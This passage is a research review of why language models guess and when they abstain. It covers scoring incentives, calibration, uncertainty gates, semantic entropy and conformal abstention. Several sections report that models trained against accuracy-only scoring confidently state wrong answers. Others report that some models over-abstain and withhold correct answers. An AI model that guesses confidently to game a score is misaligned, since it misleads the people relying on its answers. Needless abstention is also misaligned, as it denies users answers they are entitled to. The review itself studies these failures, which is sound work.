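Results on the robot questions also need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues found that simple text classifiers could sort the questions into answerable and unanswerable with about 85% accuracy without seeing any video. Words such as "who" and "design" revealed which group many questions belonged to. A model could therefore score well by learning how people write unanswerable questions, but fail when an ordinary-looking question has no answer.

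The second study that favours size is by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave reasoning models maths problems with information missing or conditions that made no sense. These are the shares of unanswerable problems on which the models correctly abstained, on a set drawn mostly from competition maths and on an easier set of word problems:

| Models | Competition maths | Word problems |
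|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B to 14B | 21% to 37% | 48% to 50% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 14B | 47% to 54% | 80% to 82% |

Each set has about 300 unanswerable problems, so only the first of these gains is large enough to rule out chance with much confidence. That gain may come less from recognising the flaw in a problem than from reaching a conclusion within the token limit. The 7-billion-parameter model reached no conclusion within its limit on 54% of the unanswerable competition problems and invented an answer to 25%. The 14-billion-parameter model used about a fifth fewer tokens, so it may have reached a conclusion more often, which would have given it more opportunities to abstain.

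Liu and colleagues found signs that the models had often already recognised the flaw. When they interrupted a model that was repeating its reasoning and asked for its answer, it could correctly abstain on more than half of those problems. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with more than 80% accuracy for most models by the end of their reasoning. They used this classifier to trigger an extra instruction to stop and abstain. With this instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 74% of the unanswerable competition problems, twice the rate of the unmodified 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on answerable problems fell from 70% to 67%.

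BullshitBench v2, a broader test that Arena presents on its website, has 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Among models of known size, larger ones also tended to object more often, but the link was loose. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, clearly rejected 78% of the questions, while the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 clearly rejected 13%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help models reject the questions.

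### How the format can change the effect of size

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on the same questions in three formats, so their results can show how much the design of a test matters. They used reading-comprehension questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. In their main format, answer pooling, the model reads a passage, five questions about it and a single list of all 20 options, and must match each question to an option. The researchers then deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions and told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing.

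Seven of the eight open-weight models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, still chose an answer for 87% to 100% of the questions that no longer had one. The eighth, Gemma 4 26B, did so for 68%, and the best commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, for 17%. Accuracy on the questions that still had answers was a poor predictor of this behaviour. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on those questions, but chose an answer for 28% and 70% of the unanswerable ones, respectively.

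In the other two formats, the model saw each question separately with its own options. One gave permission to answer "none" only in the instructions, and the other also printed "none of these" as an option. Three families in the study include models of two sizes. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that the smaller and then the larger model answered anyway:

| Models | Pooled options | Separate questions, "none" in instructions | Separate questions, "none" printed |
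|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 97% to 92% | 81% to 58% | 56% to 55% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 100% to 99% | 98% to 78% | 46% to 52% |
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | 87% to 88% | 58% to 57% | 52% to 44% |

The measured gain from model size depends on the question format. In the middle format, the larger Gemma and Qwen models are better at abstaining by 20 points or more. With pooled options, the gain is at most five points. With "none" printed, Gemma shows almost no change and the larger Qwen model does slightly worse. For gpt-oss, the only clear gain is in the last format.

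Printing "none" as an option lowered the rate of wrong answering for every model, probably because it made abstaining one of the listed choices. It also led ten of the eleven models to reject more questions whose answer was present. Qwen3 8B never rejected such questions with pooled options, but rejected 19% of them when "none" was printed. Qwen3 32B rejected 11%, but wrongly answered a few more of the unanswerable questions than the 8B model did.

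Pooling is a hard test. After a question's correct answer is removed, the wrong options written for it stay in the list, next to plausible answers to the other questions. The models had to answer directly, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they had little chance to check every candidate. The passage still contains the answer to each question, so the model has to notice that the right option is missing from the list. This is different from noticing that a question lacks necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine.

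These differences could explain much of the disagreement between the other studies. The main AbstentionBench comparison, which gave models no special encouragement to abstain, found almost no effect of size. Liu and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and allowed up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If larger models detect more flaws but tend to answer anyway, their advantage would show up mainly when the prompt offers the option to abstain. The pooled results suggest that offering this option is not always enough, since the prompt used there also allowed "none" and most of the open models hardly used it.

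## Is it size or training that decides how often a model abstains?

On current evidence, training affects how often a model abstains more than size does. A model abstains when its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right falls below a threshold. Size mainly affects the estimate, because a larger model has learned more facts and so has low estimates for fewer questions. Training can change the threshold so much that models of the same size abstain on 4% or 70% of the same questions.

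### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from guessing is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For a question about someone's birthday, a random date has a higher expected score than "I don't know" because it will be right about once in 365 times.

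A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure therefore gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses an average of 0.6 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

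This calculation does not include the number of parameters. A larger model has a higher *p* on more questions, but as long as wrong answers are not penalized, guessing every time is the best policy for a model of any size.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmarks influence models through their developers, who choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. They found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. They also found that when GPT-5 answered SimpleQA questions only if two of its attempts agreed, its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, but its accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, which would lower its place on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

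Test scores are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate replies during post-training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers lowers abstention in reasoning models. This kind of training has the same effect as the scoring rule above, but acts on the model directly.

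Developers can also train models to abstain despite the incentive to guess. GPT-6 Astra guessed far less than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, although most other benchmarks presumably still gave no credit for abstaining. This does not refute Kalai and colleagues, because AA-Omniscience is a prominent test that penalises wrong answers.

### Why some errors survive pretraining

The scoring argument explains why models keep guessing, but not why they produce false statements in the first place. To explain these, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Even assuming that all of the text is true, they derive a minimum error rate.

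They start from an easier task than writing, which is sorting statements into true and false. Half of the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

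*V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text at the cut-off. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. If a model has to state birthdays it could not have learned, it sorts true dates from false ones no better than chance. It therefore misclassifies half of the statements, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%.

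Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, based on how many appear in it exactly once. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. In a simplified setting where no answer can be worked out from any other, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear once. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Extra parameters cannot push the error rate below this minimum, because they add nothing to the text.

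Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers only models whose probabilities match the text. For example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never states a falsehood. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only before post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic 2024 result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But their proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat an abstention as a valid reply.

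Models are well known for inventing academic references, which is harder for the theory to explain. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few references should appear only once and models should seldom get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues reply that their formula gives only a minimum, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Smith and colleagues' test of references showed that size does help here. Larger models can remove errors caused by poor storage, but not errors about facts that were never in the text.

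### Two small models with similar knowledge

OpenAI's 2025 blog post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction never to abstain.

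| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| 2026, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| 2026, told never to abstain | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to answer, they got almost the same share right. The 56-percentage-point difference in wrong answers on the plain questions therefore came almost entirely from differences in when they abstained.

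GPT-5-mini was also good at choosing which questions to answer. When told never to abstain, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. So about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. OpenAI has not published the size of either model or said exactly what it changed in training. But accuracy on this kind of question follows size closely, so a large difference in size would probably have led to a clear difference in accuracy when both models had to guess.

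### Do models act on their confidence?

To abstain well, a model needs some internal sign of doubt, and its decision has to depend on that sign. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as four-option multiple choice. GPT-4o first had to pick one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of its choice as its confidence. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option and a warning to be careful.

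GPT-4o's confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or wording. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. To test whether confidence causes the change in abstention, the researchers also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 28% of questions when unaltered, 7% when they shifted its activity towards the pattern found in confident answers, and 66.5% when they shifted it the other way.

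GPT-4o abstained because of low confidence, but it didn't choose well which questions to skip. When it had to answer, it was right on 63.7% of the questions. With the fifth option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. It gave up more right answers (34 percentage points) than wrong ones (23 points), and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only to 69%.

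In a final round, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of just 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the wording used for GPT-4o, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

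Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a similar test on smaller open models and got a very different result. The main group was four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. They answered short factual questions under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, which told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below *t*. An abstention earned *t* points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, which creates the same incentive as the penalty.

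At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point with that line, and lowered it by 5.5 points without it. On average, the models treated 13.5% of the questions inconsistently, for example by abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

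Moon also tested models without requiring them to estimate their own confidence. Moon gave each model its own earlier answer, the probability that that answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models scored 0.04.

The two studies differ on whether a stated threshold changes what a model does, perhaps partly because of their formats. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple choice, listed abstention as an option, tried a wider range of thresholds and told models to rate their confidence first. In Moon's test, the added line raised abstention to 93% at the lowest threshold, which left little room for a further increase. But some other models in that study abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line and also hardly reacted to the threshold.

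The models themselves probably matter too. Kalai and colleagues gave the same rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and with one exception, they abstained more each time the threshold rose. Size could explain that, but so could better training. Gemma 3 27B is no larger than the biggest models in Moon's study. Neither study found a model that followed the threshold exactly. Even the four commercial models answered too often at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

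### Large differences at the same size

Moon's results include several models of nearly equal size and three pairs from the same developer. The table shows how often each model abstained at a threshold of 0.75.

| Model | Parameters | Rule only | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 8B | 4% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 6% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 | 7B | 6% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 54% | 89% |
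| OLMo 3 | 7B | 70% | 97% |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 17% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | 36% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 32B | 67% | 80% |

Among the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, abstention under the rule alone ranged from 4% to 70%. Size had no consistent effect. The larger OLMo 2 model abstained 30 percentage points more often than the smaller one, but the two OLMo 3 models abstained at nearly the same rate. The larger Qwen3 model abstained more than the smaller one under the rule alone, but less once the prompt included the extra line. Post-training does not explain all the differences between models of equal size, because OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 were also pretrained on different text.

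To vary training alone, Moon trained OLMo 3 7B further on about 2,300 trivia questions. The examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 and showed the model answering only when its estimated chance of being right was high enough. At a threshold of 0.75, its abstention rate rose from about 70% to 99%. But it had not learned the rule, since it answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. When asked to reply in a few words, it answered over 93% of questions at 0.75. Training on four thresholds instead of two made it answer more often at lower thresholds, as it should, but asking for a short reply still reversed the increase in abstention.

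Researchers can change how often a model abstains even more directly, without training it. Lim and colleagues compared models' internal activity on answerable and unanswerable questions and found one direction shared by three kinds of unanswerable question. They then shifted the activity of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B along that direction. On answerable questions that the models had previously attempted, abstention rose from zero to between 78% and 100%, depending on the model and question set. On trivia questions not used to find the direction, it rose to between 88% and 93%.

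The models had the same parameters and stored facts, so a model can abstain often without being larger or storing more facts. The abstentions were not useful, because every question had an answer. Lim and colleagues also found that changing a model's tendency to abstain can affect its safety behaviour, even though abstention and refusal are distinct. Developers who adjust either abstention or refusal therefore need to test the other.

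Commercial models differ just as widely. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question had four answers and the option "I abstain from answering", and each model was asked it three times. The shares below are for questions whose correct answer was among the options. The abstention rates are as published, and the other two columns are calculated from the study's overall scores.

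| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 34% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 40% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 45% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 56% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 57% | 37% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 42% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 52% | 48% |

OpenAI's models are at both ends of the table. Sol answered almost every question and got 58% right. Astra answered just over a third of the questions and got about 90% of those right. Astra therefore gave far fewer wrong answers than Sol, but also many fewer right ones.

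When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 points on average, and by 11 for Astra. The models therefore differ mostly in how readily they answer in general, and little in whether they notice that the right option is missing. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialists reviewed them, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. Such errors could shift accuracy by a few points, but they would not explain why the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% on the same questions.

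### What size still contributes

Of the three Claude models in the Arctic test, Sonnet abstained most, Opus less and Fable least, which is the reverse of their order by capability. Size could explain this, because if all three need about the same confidence before they answer, the one that knows most will abstain least. However, Anthropic does not publish their sizes and may have trained them differently.

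Size may also improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The classic evidence is a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises the study as finding that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could assess their own answers. A model with this ability could abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong.

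Post-training can undo some of this at a fixed size. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change in all four of the small open models. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other, raised their overconfidence by an average of 9 percentage points but hardly changed their accuracy.

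Simply rescaling all of a model's probabilities by a single number removes most of this kind of overconfidence. But rescaling cannot change which answers the model is more confident in, and abstaining well depends on that order. Kumaran and colleagues found that when a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-4o was more confident in the right one about 90% of the time. The figure for Gemma 3 27B was 62%, where chance would be 50%. GPT-4o may be the larger model, but its size is not public, so this is only a hint that size improves the ordering. Given how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, GPT-4o's abstentions were surprisingly poorly targeted. Had it abstained on the questions where its confidence was lowest, far more than 69% of its remaining answers should have been right.

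OpenAI argues that abstaining when appropriate can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can answer any question in Māori with "I don't know", whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct. Calibration also takes much less computation than accuracy. OpenAI's argument is consistent with the very low hallucination rates of some small models on AA-Omniscience, although those models may just be abstaining on nearly every question.

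Larger models may be better at applying a stated rule. When Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the larger model responded more to the threshold in three families. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 on the measure of this response, while the 3-to-8-billion-parameter models averaged 0.04. Yet when Qwen3 14B had to assess its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate by only 3 percentage points. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, OLMo 2 32B averaged 0.33 points per question, while every version of the smaller OLMo 2 scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time. The larger model can answer more questions correctly and also abstained more often, so it is unclear how much of its higher score came from better decisions about when to answer.

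## How many errors can an uncertainty gate remove, and how many answers does it cost?

An uncertainty gate can remove most of a model's wrong answers, but it usually withholds many right ones too. Zhang and colleagues tightened a gate on a 7-billion-parameter model until the model answered 49% of trivia questions instead of 74%. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 8.5%. On a harder set of questions, the gate let through only 15% of the answers, and a quarter of those were still wrong.

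The models in Moon's study hardly changed how often they abstained when given a stricter threshold. A gate avoids this problem by moving the decision outside the model. The model always answers, and separate software releases the answer only if a confidence signal reaches a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases.

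To set the threshold, a developer needs held-out questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the signal. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is to pick the most lenient threshold that keeps the error rate among the answered held-out questions at or below a target. Suppose the target is 10% and there are 1,000 held-out questions. If 60 of the 600 most confident answers are wrong, and including any number of less confident answers would raise the error rate above 10%, the threshold is the confidence of the 600th answer.

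### Confidence signals

Token probability is the signal that takes the least extra computation. A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the gate only has to combine these into a score for the whole answer. But the score also reflects wording and length. A model that would always answer Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", and a long answer has a low total probability whether or not it is right.

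A gate can also use the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In one method, called P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the gate uses the probability the model gives the word "True" as the confidence. In another, the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, while a signal taken from inside the 7-billion-parameter model separated them almost perfectly.

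A third option is to sample several replies to the same question, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and count how many match. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, took ten extra samples from Google's Gemini Pro and had the same model judge how many meant the same as its main answer. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) found that signals predicted errors much better with random sampling than with methods that always follow the most likely path, which can hide a model's uncertainty.

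Finally, a separate verifier can score the answer, such as another language model that compares the answer with a source. The gate in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* also acts on a measured lack of support. A probe is a lighter verifier, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. It adds almost no computation per question, but someone first has to mark a set of the model's answers right or wrong.

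### Semantic entropy from five samples

Semantic entropy, introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D.

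Suppose five samples use five different wordings, but three mean G12C and two mean G12D. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. This leaves two clusters, with shares of 3/5 and 2/5, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The entropy would be 0 if all five samples had the same meaning, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if each had a different meaning. Treating every wording as a separate answer would also give 1.61 here, although there are only two meanings. A gate that withholds answers with entropy above 0.6 would withhold this one but release an answer if the samples split four to one, which gives an entropy of 0.50. This calculation counts samples equally, while the standard version weights them by the probabilities the model gave them.

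Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for each answer. It is 0.67 whether the gate is checking G12C or G12D, although G12C would score higher on a count of matching samples. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues raise this as an objection to using semantic entropy in a gate.

Researchers often compare signals by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC, over 30 combinations of model and task, of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and 0.69 for both ordinary entropy and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The classifier scored lower when its training questions came from a different dataset.

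These results depend on good clustering. Farquhar and colleagues' software separated answers that gave the full launch date of BSkyB's digital service from those that gave only the year, so the model looked uncertain when it was not. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) clustered answers only if their text matched exactly. Semantic entropy then scored 0.52 on trivia questions, while simple agreement between samples scored 0.82 on the same questions. Kotte attributes the low score to the crude clustering rather than to semantic entropy itself.

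In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), adding ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC of all 16 signals tested on Llama 3.1 8B, because samples can differ even when the model can answer each reading of the question correctly.

### What a better signal saves

A gate can only withhold answers, so its value depends on how well its signal ranks wrong answers below right ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 59% of answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

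The table applies those two shares to a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Every gate withholds 300 answers, so coverage is always 70%.

| Gate | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Wrong among the 700 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| Poor signal | 177 | 123 | 32% |
| Good signal | 255 | 45 | 21% |
| Perfect signal | 300 | 0 | 14% |

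With the good signal, the gate removes 78 more errors than with the poor one and withholds 78 fewer right answers. Even the perfect signal leaves 100 errors, because 400 answers are wrong and the gate withholds only 300.

The cost per error also rises as the gate becomes stricter, because the answers with the lowest confidence, which go first, are the most likely to be wrong. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B with a semantic-entropy gate, at three settings on each set of questions:

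| Questions | Share answered | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74% | 23% |
| | 56% | 12% |
| | 49% | 8.5% |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 52% | 47% |
| | 33% | 34% |
| | 15% | 20% |
| PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 37% | 53% |
| | 19% | 33% |
| | 15% | 25% |

When the gate lowered coverage on TriviaQA from 74% to 56%, 57% of the additional answers it withheld were wrong. When it lowered coverage further, to 49%, only 35% of the additional answers it withheld were wrong, so it withheld nearly two right answers for each wrong one. PopQA is much harder for a model of this size, and the gate had to withhold 85% of the answers for three in four of the remaining ones to be right.

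A strong gate chose when to abstain about as well as a model trained to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared the gate with TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstentions. The original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained, almost the same share as for the semantic-entropy gate. At equal coverage, TruthRL still made fewer errors, 27% against 31%, because the training had also improved its answers. Models trained only to answer accurately and then gated with a probe had an error rate of 26%. The gate's threshold could also be adjusted, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases.

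### A plain instruction to abstain

Instructing a model in the prompt to admit when it doesn't know is much simpler than adding a gate, but it is hard to predict how many answers will be lost. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open models, each with at most about 8 billion parameters, on 8,920 questions about laws and court cases. A typical question asked who wrote the majority opinion in a named case. The researchers ran each model with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it could not answer correctly.

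The table shows the results for SaulLM, a version of Mistral 7B with further training on legal text. Precision here means selective accuracy.

| Prompt | Instruction to abstain | Precision | Abstained | Right, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | No | 60.9% | 0.1% | 60.9% |
| No examples | Yes | 68.3% | 85.6% | 9.9% |
| Five examples | No | 62.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| Five examples | Yes | 81.2% | 39.8% | 48.9% |

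Without examples, the instruction removed errors on about 35% of all questions but removed right answers on 51%. About 60% of the answers it removed were therefore right, almost the same share as if SaulLM had abstained at random. With five worked examples in the prompt, it removed errors on 26% of the questions and right answers on 14%. None of the examples showed an abstention. El Hamdani and colleagues found that models learned from examples what type and format of answer a question called for, which may also have helped them detect when they lacked such an answer.

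The same instruction had very different effects on other models. Without examples, the original Mistral 7B's precision rose from 58.5% to 65.3%, almost as large a gain as SaulLM's, while it abstained on only 15% of questions. Gemma 2B became less precise. With examples, Llama 2 abstained on 83% of questions and Llama 3 on 3%. These are early models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but an instruction has no threshold that a developer can adjust after seeing how many answers are lost.

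### Errors made with full confidence

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat the same error in every sample, which gives the wrong answer a semantic entropy of zero, the highest possible confidence. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and acknowledge that it misses consistent ones.

Phillips and colleagues found many such errors. When they tested Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, a large group of right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of about zero, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. On biomedical questions, gates based on entropy could not bring the error rate of Ministral 8B below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. When the researchers used held-out questions to set a threshold for a strict target error rate, the error rate on new questions was well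 above the target.

The same problem can leave a gate with no useful strict setting. On TriviaQA, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' gate that counts matching samples answered 86% of the questions when wrong answers were allowed on up to 20% of all questions, but none when the limit was 10%. Apparently, even the answers that matched all ten samples included too many errors, and the only stricter setting was to withhold everything. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related failure on questions with deliberately corrupted context. The researchers could not make a semantic-entropy gate strict enough to match the alternative's coverage, and the gate kept answering most of those questions.

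Phillips and colleagues improved their gates by combining entropy with a probe, because the probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. The two signals often made different mistakes. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), and the probe did for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). The combination was better than entropy alone in most tests, but it did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets on the hardest medical questions. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make fewer errors of this kind, or different ones.

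### Conformal abstention

A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on held-out questions may let through more on new ones, especially if there were few held-out questions. Conformal abstention adds a correction that gives a mathematical guarantee. In Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version, the developer chooses a limit α on the share of all questions that may receive a wrong answer. If *w* is the number of wrong answers that a threshold releases on *n* held-out questions, the procedure picks the most lenient threshold for which

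(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator counts the answer to the next question as wrong. With 999 held-out questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may release at most 49 wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, 1/(n + 1) is already above 5%, so the gate must withhold every answer, as it did when the researchers used 10 or 15 questions.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same pool meet this condition. If the questions are exchangeable, the next one is no more likely than any of the others to get a wrong answer. The guarantee holds even if the signal is poor, but the gate then has to withhold more answers to stay within the limit.

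Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested this with scheduling puzzles, such as working out when someone could have visited a library. Without a gate, Gemini Pro answered about 12% of them wrongly. These are the results with a limit of 5% and 3,200 held-out puzzles:

| Signal | Withheld | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 61% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
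| Number of matching samples | 41% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Model's estimate of that number | 33% | 3.5% | 5.2% |

All three gates met the limit, but the gate based on token probability withheld about six right answers for every wrong one, while the other two withheld about three. Token probability did badly partly because many of the answers were long. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it was competitive with the other signals.

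The last column shows a weakness of this guarantee. With token probability, nearly 10% of the answers that users received were wrong, only slightly fewer than the 12% without a gate. The gate met its limit mainly by answering fewer questions. A developer who wants at most 5% of released answers to be wrong needs a guarantee on selective risk instead.

Another limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that a particular set of held-out questions can still produce a threshold that lets through too many errors, for example if the set happens to contain unusually easy questions.

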